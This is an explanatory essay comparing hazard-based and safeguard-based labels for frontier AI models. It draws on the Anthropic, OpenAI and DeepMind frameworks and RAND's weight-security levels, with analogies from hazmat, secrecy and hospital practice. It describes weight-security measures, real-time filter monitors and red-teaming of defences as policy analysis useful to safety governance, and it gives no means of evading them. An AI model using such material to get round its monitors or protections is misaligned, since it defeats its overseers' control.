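# Labeling AI systems by the protections they require or by what they can do

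## What a label on an AI system can name

A safety label on an AI system is a short name or number that indicates how dangerous the system is or how strongly its developer has to protect it. Developers use such labels in their frontier AI safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage severe risks as their models grow more capable. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated a framework, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review initiated by governments.

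Many of the promises in these frameworks are "if-then commitments", in which a company agrees to add stronger safeguards if a model reaches a described level of ability, which developers call a capability threshold. A label can grade either the danger (a hazard label) or the protection (a safeguard label). The two would be interchangeable if every grade of danger had exactly one protection and every reader knew the pairings, but each company writes its own pairings, and several have revised theirs.

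Take an invented model called Heron, and three statements about it:

- Heron can help a novice make a biological weapon.
- Heron must run behind level-3 protections.
- Heron is low risk as deployed.

All three statements can be true at the same time. The statement about the novice concerns Heron's ability, so it holds whether the model is on a guarded server or a stolen disk. The statement about level 3 concerns a rule, and it could become false if the company rewrote the rule, even if Heron stayed the same. "Low risk as deployed" concerns the model together with its current filters and users. If a thief copied Heron's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and ran it without the filters, the claim of low risk would become false, while the other two statements would remain true.

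Readers also cannot safely infer one statement about a model from another. A model can require level-3 protections while its ability to do something terrible remains an open question. In 2025, as Bengio and colleagues record, several developers strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

### Hazard, exposure, risk and safeguard

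A hazard is a source of possible harm, regardless of any protection around it. Petrol is a hazard even in a sealed can. For AI, the hazard that most schemes grade is a dangerous capability, and a capability is something the system can do. Bengio and colleagues' definition of capability also covers how competently the system performs a task "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because a model with a web browser and specialist tools may manage what the bare model cannot. Even a label that names only a hazard therefore needs to note the conditions under which the capability was measured.

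Exposure is the extent to which people, or things they value, come within reach of the hazard. For an AI model, exposure depends largely on how the developer releases the model. It differs greatly between opening a model to a small group of testers, offering the same model through an online service that the developer controls, and posting its weights for anyone to download.

Risk is how likely and how severe harm is, after accounting for exposure and protections. A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk, such as a filter on answers, a rule about who may have an account, or security around the weights. Most such safeguards make a dangerous ability harder to access without removing it.

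The risk can change greatly while the hazard stays the same, as some made-up numbers illustrate. If 200 people a year tried to build a biological weapon with Heron's help, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without safeguards, there would be 200 × 1/10,000 = 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years. If identity checks and filters stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, the rate would fall to 0.0002 a year, or one every 5,000 years. If the weights then leaked, it would return to 0.02 or higher.

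Whether one attack in 5,000 years is a "low" risk depends partly on its severity. If an attack killed a million people, the expected toll would still be 200 deaths a year. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no explicit numerical threshold for risk. A "low risk" label on an AI system is therefore usually somebody's judgement, and another person with the same facts might choose a different label.

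### Required, installed and adequate protection

Required protection is the safeguards that a rule requires a system to have, as in the statement that Heron must run behind level-3 protections. Installed protection is the safeguards the system actually has. Protection is adequate if it keeps the risk acceptable against the people who will actually try to get around it. Much of the confusion over safety levels comes from switching between these three ideas.

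Suppose level 3 requires a filter on answers, identity checks on users and hardened storage for the weights. The company has built the filter and the checks, but the storage is behind schedule. Heron is a level-3 model in the sense that the level-3 rule applies to it, but it does not yet have level-3 protection. Once the storage is ready, an inspector with a checklist could confirm that the installed protection matches the required protection. The checklist would not show whether the storage could withstand a foreign intelligence service, because that takes evidence about attackers. Conversely, if Heron turned out to be less capable than its developer feared, the filter and the checks alone might have been adequate all along, even though the company was breaking its own rule.

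Someone who reads "Level 3" on a product page could take it to mean that the rule applies, that the safeguards are in place, or that the product is safe. Each claim requires a different kind of evidence, and for AI some of that evidence is thin. Bengio and colleagues write that a framework's practical effect depends on how well and how fully a company carries it out. In February 2026 they found few outside assessments of compliance and no standardised external audits. They also call it unclear whether current safeguards will work well enough for more capable systems.

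### Older labels: dangerous cargo and state secrets

Older labeling schemes also had to choose between naming the danger and naming the protection. US transport regulations divide dangerous cargo into nine classes, and nearly all the names in *Hazardous material classes and index to hazard class definitions*, from the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), describe dangers, such as flammable gas, poisonous gas, corrosive material and "dangerous when wet". The class numbers distinguish kinds of danger but do not rank them, so the higher number on a Class 8 corrosive does not mean it is more dangerous than a Class 1 explosive.

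The regulations use a second grade, the "packing group", for the degree of danger. *How to Use the Hazardous Materials Regulations*, from the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the agency in charge, describes three groups: I for great danger, II for medium and III for minor. For flammable liquids, the group depends on two physical measurements, the boiling point and the flash point (the temperature at which the vapour can catch fire). A liquid that starts to boil at 35 °C or below belongs in group I. Liquids with a higher boiling point go into group II if their flash point is under 23 °C, and into group III if it is between 23 °C and 60 °C. The group determines how strong the container has to be.

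Despite its name, a packing group grades the danger of the cargo, and the packaging requirements follow from that grade. The shipper determines the class and the group, and a shipping document must include a signed-off statement that the cargo, including its packaging, complies with the rules. Emergency crews also use the hazard information at accidents, where the container may have burst and a label describing only the container would be of little help.

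US security classification is harder to sort. The rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which still governed the system in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office, the federal body that oversees classification. The order defines each level by the damage to national security that one could reasonably expect from unauthorized disclosure: "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret, "serious damage" for Secret, and "damage" for Confidential. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe that damage.

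By definition, then, "Secret" is a hazard label. But the word itself is closer to an instruction to keep something secret. A person who sees it stamped on a folder learns how to treat the folder, but not what harm a leak would cause. The Nixon administration's *Executive Order 11652*, from 1972, included both ideas in its definitions. It described each marking by the protection the information required, and made expected damage the test for assigning it. The 2009 order kept expected damage in the definitions but dropped the degree of protection.

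| Marking | Protection in the 1972 definition | Damage in the 2009 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | "the highest degree of protection" | "exceptionally grave damage" |
| Secret | "a substantial degree of protection" | "serious damage" |
| Confidential | "protection" | "damage" |

Other rules specify the protection. The eCFR's *Storage* section allows Top Secret material only in an approved security container, a vault or a specially constructed open storage area, and it requires further controls. For a container, one permitted control is an inspection by a cleared employee every two hours. For government contractors, the eCFR also lists which storage paragraph applies to each marking. A list like this is a mapping rule, which sets the protection that each level of hazard requires. The packing groups also need a mapping rule, to match each degree of danger to a type of container.

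Agencies also use the same words to grade people. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) describes a clearance as an agency's finding that a person is eligible to see classified information, with levels that match those of the documents. To get access, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the particular information for their work. "Top Secret" can thus indicate how much harm a document would do if leaked, how it must be stored, and how far an agency trusts an employee.

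The 2009 order lets a few senior officials, including the Secretary of Defense, set up a special access program when the threat to specific information is exceptional and the normal access criteria for its level would not be enough. Two documents can therefore have the same marking and the same grade of expected damage but need different protection.

Secrecy classification and AI labeling also differ in how doubt is resolved. An official who has significant doubt about which classification level fits must choose the lower one, whereas the AI developers who could not rule out a dangerous capability in 2025 applied the stronger safeguards. A high safeguard label on a model may therefore mean only that nobody could rule out a serious harm, while a "Secret" stamp should mean that an official could describe one. Both conventions are defensible, but a reader who assumes that a safeguard label works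 like a "Secret" stamp will think the developer has established more than it has.

A label has a definition, which determines when it applies, and a name, which is all most people will see. The two can refer to different things. Transport regulators, for example, name packing groups after the protection but define them by the danger. An AI company could likewise define a level by a test of what the model can do and name it after the safeguards that level requires.

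### Three tests and four positions

One of three tests for choosing between labels for AI is whether an outsider can check the label. An inspector with a sample of a liquid can measure its flash point to check whether the shipper chose the right packing group. An outsider can't check a "Secret" stamp without reading the document, which the stamp is meant to prevent. *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls the overuse of such stamps "rampant". For AI, checking a hazard label requires testing the model, while checking a safeguard label requires inspecting filters, access rules and security, and an overseer may be allowed to do only one of these.

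Another test is what the public takes the label to mean, which can remain unclear even after long use. "Secret" and "Top Secret" have been official markings for more than half a century, yet ISOO's *Unpacking “It’s Classified” One Secret at a Time* still describes classification as "only vaguely defined in the public imagination", despite its appearances in films and on television.

The remaining test is whether lawmakers can use the label. A safety law of this kind needs a condition and a duty. In the transport rules, the packing group sets the condition and the packaging standards set the duty, and the regulator controls both. An AI hazard label could supply the condition and a safeguard label could supply the duty, but a legislature that borrowed either from a company's framework would rely on a definition that the company can rewrite.

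People hold four main positions on how to label AI systems. Some would name the protection a system requires, as Anthropic does with its AI Safety Levels. Others would name what the system could do, as OpenAI does when it rates a capability "High" or "Critical". A third group would keep separate scales for danger and protection, as biologists do when they grade a microbe and then choose a biosafety level for the laboratory. A fourth would replace levels with a safety case, a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

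## The case for naming the safeguard

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is the best-known user of a safeguard label. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are numbered sets of protections, with higher numbers for stronger protection. At first, Anthropic also used these numbers for models, and it took a year to separate the two meanings.

### From levels of model to levels of protection

Anthropic (2023) introduced the levels in September 2023, in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and modeled them loosely on laboratory biosafety levels. A table gave each level one row. The ASL-3 row first described a kind of model, one that had low-level autonomous abilities or would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. It then listed the measures Anthropic would need for storing such a model's weights and for letting anyone use it. The label "ASL-3" covered both the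 dangerous kind of model and the protections it required.

In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it intended "ASL-N" primarily as a set of safety measures, but that it was "colloquially useful" to also call a model ASL-N if its capabilities merited those measures. Much of the policy, however, treated the levels as labels for models. It defined ASL-2 as a class of models that included Claude 2. It also described ASL-3 as characterizing a model's "underlying knowledge and abilities", whether or not safety training kept the model from using them, which makes ASL-3 a hazard label.

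When a level bundles several protections, every model at that level gets all of them, even those it doesn't need. Suppose a model called Heron could greatly speed up AI research but knew nothing useful about weapons. The main worry would be someone stealing its weights, so it would need strong security. Extra filters against weapons questions would add little safety and would frustrate chemists.

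Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on October 15, 2024, narrowed "ASL" to mean only groups of technical and operational safeguards. It moved the dangers to a separate list of capability thresholds and added a rule, called "Required Safeguards", that mapped thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic said this let it target safeguards at specific capabilities instead of at "broad model categories". The policy also divided the safeguards into a deployment standard for a model's use and a security standard for its weights, and a threshold could require one without the other.

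| What the model can do | Deployment standard | Security standard |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 |
| Automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, or dramatically accelerate AI progress | No upgrade specified | At least ASL-3 |
| Significantly enhance sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks | Undecided | Undecided |

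With separate lists of capabilities and safeguards, Anthropic could change one without changing the other. Under the 2023 policy, a model that passed half of a set of tasks related to copying itself would have counted as ASL-3. By October 2024, Anthropic had concluded that abilities at that level did not require ASL-3 safeguards, and it demoted the threshold to a "checkpoint" that would prompt further testing. In March 2025, according to its version history, Anthropic split the AI research threshold into two and added another for weapons.

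Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published the same day as version 2.0, still followed the old usage. It introduced ASL-1 as the level "for models that have very basic capabilities", such as chess-playing bots.

### What the ASL-3 standards require

To meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, Anthropic must show that its measures withstand persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous capability. The 2024 policy sets seven criteria for this. The company must map out how an adversary could misuse the system and build several layers of defence. It must have testers attack those defences (red-teaming) and show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently get seriously useful help. It must find and repair breaches quickly, and specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk is within the accepted range. The last two criteria cover trusted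 users, who may get a version with fewer restrictions, and other companies' platforms, where the model must meet the same criteria.

The security standard requires strong protection against most people who might try to steal the weights, including criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. It excludes state programs that specifically target the company, as well as about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. By contrast, ASL-2 security only has to stop most opportunistic attackers. One of the few numbers in the stricter standard is an expectation that 5–10% of employees will work on security or something close to it.

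If a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that are not ready, Anthropic may use interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If that is impossible, the policy requires the company to withdraw the model or, where the gap is in security, to delete the weights. It also bars Anthropic from training models of equal or greater capability until ASL-3 security is in place.

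### An instruction that staff can follow

The simplest argument for a safeguard label is that people can act on it. An engineer who runs servers can do little with the information that a model may help a novice with virology. The label "ASL-3 security" is more useful because it comes with a list of attackers and a set of criteria.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the measures intended to meet each criterion in the two standards. Employees can follow the rule for accessing model weights, for example, without knowing anything about pathogens. They must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires automatically.

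With a good mapping rule, staff could get the same instructions from a hazard label, but they would have to look them up. The safeguard label therefore has a modest advantage in a small team of specialists. The advantage grows when many people have to act quickly, or when the people doing the work have no reason to learn about the danger.

### Protection before a diagnosis

A safeguard label can also be correct before anyone knows what a model can do. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic must act as though a model has crossed a threshold unless it can make an affirmative case that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic noted that this could last for a substantial period, with no proof that the model was close to the threshold and no satisfactory way to rule it out.

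Some invented figures show why that can be sensible. Suppose extra safeguards for Heron would cost $10 million a year and would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm a year if Heron had crossed a threshold. They would be worth buying if the chance that it had crossed was above 1% ($10 million ÷ $1 billion). At a 2% chance, "Heron must run behind level-3 protections" would be a reasonable rule, even though "Heron can help a novice make a biological weapon" would probably be false.

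Anthropic faced a real case in May 2025. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had stayed under ASL-2 but had shown some improvement on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. Anthropic says that after launching Sonnet 3.7, it decided to prepare stronger protections for its next leading model, whether or not it had established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready early and expected to need practice running them.

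The next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside testers reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic still did not know whether it had crossed the CBRN threshold, and observed that this takes longer to determine as models get closer to the threshold. Crouse (2025) reports in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that the company announced on May 22 that it had put the ASL-3 protections in place. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic acknowledged that the capability question was unsettled and said it might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

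The episode partly supports the argument. "Claude Opus 4 runs under ASL-3" was true on the day of release and would have stayed true whatever the tests showed. Labeling the model as having the dangerous capability would have gone beyond the evidence, and labeling it as lacking the capability would have been reckless. A hazard scheme could add a grade for "not ruled out", but that grade would describe the state of the tests more than the model.

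Still, Anthropic needed to know a good deal about the hazard to choose the label. Its policy required it to establish that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, which is a finding about capability. It also had to decide which models could stay at ASL-2. It released Claude Sonnet 4 at that level alongside Opus 4 because Sonnet 4's gains on the relevant tests were more modest. The new filters at first covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic would not have known what to filter without some idea of what the model could do. A developer can apply a safeguard label while unsure whether a model has crossed a particular capability threshold, but someone first has to know roughly where the thresholds are.

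Precaution also has drawbacks. Anthropic's filters are language models that monitor questions and answers in real time. Anthropic expected them to block some legitimate requests and moderately increase the computing required. If Opus 4 was below the threshold, its users put up with these drawbacks for little benefit.

### Hospital isolation precautions

Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. A patient with a fever and a cough may have tuberculosis, and a culture can take weeks to confirm it. The staff have to protect the other patients in the meantime.

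The US public health agency CDC set out a system of safeguard labels for hospitals in *Isolation Techniques for Use in Hospitals* (1970). It had seven categories, among them strict isolation, respiratory isolation and enteric precautions, which are for germs that spread through faeces. Each category had a colour-coded card that showed staff what to do at the bedside. In a later CDC guideline, Siegel and colleagues (2007) counted simplicity as the system's strength, because it required no decisions from the user. Its weakness was that it isolated some patients more strictly than their infection required, because diseases in the same category did not all spread in exactly the same way and the card had to be strict enough for all of them.

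In 1983 the CDC let hospitals either keep using categories or look up the precautions for each disease separately. The disease-based system came close to labeling by hazard, and it cut out the unnecessary gowns and masks, but it was more demanding for staff. In the CDC's next guideline, from 1996, Garner and the agency's advisory committee on hospital infections warned that staff could make mistakes with it if a disease was rare in their hospital or if the diagnosis was late or wrong.

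The 1996 guideline went back to a small number of categories. Standard precautions apply to every patient. Staff add contact, droplet or airborne precautions for patients with a known or suspected infection that spreads by that route. An appendix matches diseases to precautions, which makes it a mapping rule. Another list matches symptoms directly to precautions for patients without a diagnosis. For example, staff use droplet precautions for a patient with suspected meningitis until they know the cause.

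This history supports using safeguard labels for front-line work under uncertainty, and it shows their typical drawback, too much protection for some cases. But hospitals are in an easier position than Anthropic. A hospital usually gets a laboratory result eventually and can then relax or change the precautions, whereas no comparable test will show whether a model crosses a threshold. Doctors also knew from long experience which routes germs take and roughly how well a mask or a closed door works. The names the CDC settled on are also not pure safeguard labels, because "airborne" describes how the germ travels as well as what staff should guard against.

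### One vault for many dangers

Some AI safeguards, like hospital contact precautions, work against many threats. A control that keeps a thief from copying a model's weights works equally well whether the thief wants help with a virus or a cyberattack. That is why Anthropic's 2024 policy lists ASL-3 security beside two quite different thresholds. Filters on answers are far less general. A filter that Anthropic trained to recognize dangerous biology will not catch a request for malware, even on a model under "ASL-3".

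The research organization RAND (2024) took the idea furthest for security in its report on protecting model weights. It proposed five security levels (SLs), each defined by the attackers a system at that level should be able to withstand. The definitions do not mention what the model can do.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Some of the suggested measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication; basic security training |
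| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on local devices; mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organizations, industrial spies, insiders | Restricted software interfaces to the weights; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
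| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storing weights; eight independent layers |

To build the levels, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from national security, the security industry and AI companies, among others. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and used the experts' views to score how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. They then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it guards against, and adjusted the assignments after more rounds of expert comment.

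The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach. So a level can be clearly defined without anyone knowing for certain how to achieve it.

RAND also left out the mapping rule on purpose. The levels help people judge what a given set of measures is likely to achieve, but they do not determine how much security a given model needs. In a sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the approach from weights to the know-how behind AI systems. They again matched five levels to five classes of attacker, and again left organizations to decide which insights deserve protection. Other writers have turned the top level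 into requirements for AI data centres in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

Because the levels refer only to protection, people can use the same scale for what a company has and what it ought to have. In *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker's personal guess was that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3. Readers can easily compare that guess with a target of SL4 or SL5 to see how much work remains.

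G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, also grades protections. It launched its framework in February 2025 (The National, *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework*, 2025). The framework has four levels of deployment mitigations and four of security mitigations, with a separate list of capability thresholds for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. Deployment level 2, for example, includes real-time monitoring and filters on users' requests, and security level 3 includes encryption and a rule that several people must approve access.

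Some of the descriptions, however, go back to describing the hazard. In G42's public summary, security level 1 is for models with "no significant security risks", and deployment level 4 is "maximum safety protocols for high-stakes models". An engineer could build level 2 from the summary but would have to guess what level 4 requires. A safeguard label is only as informative as the list or definition behind it, and definitions tend to be least detailed for the highest levels, which nobody has had to apply yet.

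### When the list of controls goes out of date

A critic can object that any list of controls will become outdated as attackers learn and new tools appear, and that a company may end up installing measures that no longer matter. Anthropic's history gives this objection some support. The 2023 version of ASL-3 had many specific requirements, such as keeping records of the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, and testing by experts that Anthropic expected to take at least many dozens of hours per topic. A year later, Anthropic replaced many of these details with the more general criteria described above, so that it could adapt the safeguards as its understanding improved.

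The usual reply is to define a level by its result and treat the list of controls as the current best way to achieve it. RAND defines its levels this way, so the definition of SL3 can stay the same for years while the measures under it change. RAND expected its recommendations on AI-specific measures to change rapidly.

But a result is harder to specify than a list of measures. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of the 2024 policy, opens with a complaint that the new ASL-3 security standard was closer to a set of themes than to a firm if-then commitment. The original poster had hoped for rules that would be sufficient even if another laboratory adopted them. Another participant agreed that Anthropic had dropped various specifics, but pointed out that the new version was clearer about which attackers it covered and how the company had to check its defences. The original poster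 then came to think that nobody yet knew which measures would be best, so committing to particular ones in advance would waste resources, and added that strong versions of the more general commitments would require outside auditing.

That seems the right conclusion, though a definition by result can also go out of date, and less visibly. Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources of their own. A system that could hold off a criminal gang in 2024 may not hold off the same gang once the gang has better tools. The system would then no longer be at SL3, even though neither it nor the wording of the level had changed. So a level of this kind needs a date and regular retesting. Anthropic's 2024 policy calls for the ASL-3 safeguards to be approved again at least once a year.

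### When the label leaves out the reason

A safeguard label also leaves out why the protection is there. Supporters see this partly as an advantage, because a public label reading "can help make biological weapons" could attract the people a developer wants to keep away. Anthropic similarly withheld the details of the attacks it was most worried about to avoid encouraging attempts.

In practice, the label concealed little. Only the CBRN threshold required ASL-3 deployment measures, so anyone who knew the policy could infer the danger from the label. Anthropic gave the threshold a matching number, "CBRN-3". Its announcement also named the danger, as did the press. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a TIME article that linked the ASL-3 protections to the chance that the model could help novices build bioweapons.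 A safeguard label conceals a danger only if several dangers require the same level and the developer does not explain which one applies.

If the developer does stay silent, outsiders, such as a government deciding how worried to be, cannot tell from "ASL-3" whether tests found a dangerous ability or merely failed to rule one out. The silence can also cause problems inside the company, because an employee deciding whether to exempt a vaccine researcher from the filters needs to know what the filters are for.

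Defenders of safeguard labels answer that the reason belongs in a document beside the label, as a diagnosis belongs in a patient's chart. In 2024 Anthropic committed to writing a capability report on what a model can do and a safeguards report on how well its protections work, and to publishing summaries of both when it deploys the model. For Opus 4, it did explain its doubts publicly. This is a good answer as long as the developer keeps writing the reports and the people who need them can read them, which a numbered label can't guarantee.

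## The case for naming the capability or hazard

A hazard label states why a system needs protection, and a separate document specifies the protection. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both grade what a model could do and then decide how to guard it. The rationale is that a company can delay, weaken or rewrite its safeguards without changing what the model can do. But someone must first determine what the model can do, which has become harder as models have improved.

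### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three "tracked categories" of capability and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. OpenAI describes a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open up new ones. Severe harm here means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

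| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws across many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
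| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Does research at a superhuman level, or speeds up AI progress to five times its 2024 pace for several months |

The Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to "zero-day exploits", attacks through flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. To meet the first of the threshold's two conditions, a model has to produce working exploits, with no human help, "in many hardened real-world critical systems", so breaking into one neglected website would not count.

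A High rating means that OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. A Critical rating requires such safeguards during development too, since a model that capable could do damage or be stolen before its release. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI did not specify the safeguards for Critical models but said it would halt further development until it had done so.

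The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, was closer to a risk label. OpenAI gave each model one score before safeguards and another after them, on a scale from low to critical. The second score determined whether OpenAI could release the model, and Fortune (2025) reports that the company had promised to release nothing above "medium". A "medium" model might therefore know little about viruses, or it might know a great deal and have good filters. If someone stole the more knowledgeable model and ran it without the filters, its "medium" score would be wrong. Under the 2025 version, adding filters does not change a model's rating, and OpenAI decides separately whether the filters are good enough.

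OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, but it still used the 2025 thresholds to rate new models in September. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023.

### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) uses "Critical Capability Levels" (CCLs), the levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. The company sets them by identifying the main ways a model could lead to such harm, and then the minimum abilities the model would need. It recommends a security level for each CCL, based on the goals of RAND's five security levels.

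| Critical Capability Level | What it describes | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior where the stakes are high | 2+ |
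| AI research acceleration | Has already sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | 3 |
| AI research automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | 4 |

Level 2+ is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Version 3.1 also added Tracked Capability Levels, which mark abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm.

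DeepMind assesses a model's hazard separately from its risk. The company first assesses "inherent risk" by testing the model's abilities as if it had no safeguards. Each CCL has an "alert threshold" meant to warn the company before a model reaches that level. If a model reaches a CCL, DeepMind adds safeguards and then assesses the "residual risk". This second assessment also takes into account how widely the company will release the model and what rival models can already do.

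Some CCLs depend on more than capability. The one for AI research acceleration applies when a model "has been used" to speed up progress, so a model that could do this but had never been used for it would not qualify. The CBRN and cyber levels refer to expected harm, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how well the world could defend itself. If every hospital and power company improved its security, an unchanged model could drop below the cyber level. Even a careful hazard label therefore needs a date, because the hazard depends partly on conditions outside the model.

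### Keeping the budget out of the rating

Suppose two companies have identical copies of Heron, the hypothetical model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. One company can afford guarded servers, identity checks and a large security team, while the other is close to bankruptcy. If each company writes its own rule, the poorer one has a reason to require less protection, so its copy could get a lower safeguard label. A hazard label should be the same for both copies, because either would give the novice the same help.

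The protections a company requires for a model can depend on more than what the model can do. DeepMind's framework acknowledges that powerful states might want to steal a model with strong cyber abilities, but it recommends only level 2+ security, partly because higher security would slow innovation and partly because defenders could use AI as well. DeepMind may also accept weaker security if comparable models from other companies are no better protected. Similarly, Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. These may be reasonable judgements about risk, but they don't make the model less capable. A reader who knows the capability rating can see that the company has accepted less protection for the same danger.

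The US Department of Energy offers the strongest precedent for labeling a hazard separately from the protections it requires. Federal rules sort the department's nuclear facilities, including laboratories and weapons plants, into hazard categories by how far the consequences of a radioactive release could reach.

| Hazard category | Potential consequences of a release |
|---|---|
| 1 | Significant consequences beyond the site |
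| 2 | Significant consequences on the site, beyond the immediate area |
| 3 | Significant consequences only in the immediate area |

The department's standard for assigning the categories, DOE-STD-1027, requires analysts to assume an unmitigated release. They may consider how much material there is, what form it takes and whether a fire could spread it, but they may not count on the ventilation filters or the sprinklers. Two buildings that hold the same material in the same conditions therefore get the same category, even if only one has filters. The 1992 version also gave threshold quantities, such as 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 for category 3 and 900 grams for category 2.

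A facility in any of the three categories must have a documented safety analysis that identifies the controls it needs. If filters could lower a facility's category, the facility could use them to avoid the analysis meant to establish whether they work. AI companies face the same problem. If OpenAI lowered a model's cyber rating because its filters seemed good, the model could be exempted from the scrutiny that would show whether the filters work.

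The nuclear scheme does take a little protection into account, since analysts can leave out certain sealed sources and material in robust shipping containers that have passed strict tests. More importantly, an inspector can weigh plutonium and look up the threshold, but no instrument measures how much a model would help a novice. The precedent is good evidence for grading danger without counting safeguards, but it doesn't show that anyone can grade AI as reliably.

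### Comparing models from different companies

Hazard labels should also make companies easier to compare, since models from different developers can pose the same danger even if the developers protect them differently. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists capability thresholds among the elements it finds across 12 developers' policies. One of those policies is Anthropic's, which needs thresholds to determine when its safeguard labels apply.

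For biological weapons, three of these thresholds are similar. Anthropic's 2024 policy described significant help for people with basic technical training, OpenAI's describes meaningful help for novices, and DeepMind's describes help for people with low to medium resources. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, which is nearly the same baseline.

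Anthropic called its threshold "CBRN-3", OpenAI calls its "High" and DeepMind calls its "Critical". The definitions describe roughly the same danger, but someone who compared only the words would think that a DeepMind model rated Critical was more dangerous than an OpenAI model rated High. OpenAI also has a Critical threshold in biology, which is much more demanding.

Companies would need to share definitions of hazard before their labels were comparable. They could also share definitions of protection, as DeepMind does when it borrows RAND's levels. But a shared hazard scale could remain useful even if companies never agreed on how much protection each grade should require.

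### The first Critical rating

A hazard rating can prompt precautions before the matching protection exists, as it did with OpenAI's model Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent.

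OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that, eleven days later, a significant number of training runs and tests were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure environments. The company was still working out some of its stricter requirements and putting them in place. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work.

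The possible Critical rating exposed a gap between what Astra might be able to do and how well it was protected. A label for required protection could have exposed the same gap only if OpenAI had already written down what protections a Critical model required, and it had not. The hazard label was useful here because it didn't depend on those requirements being finished.

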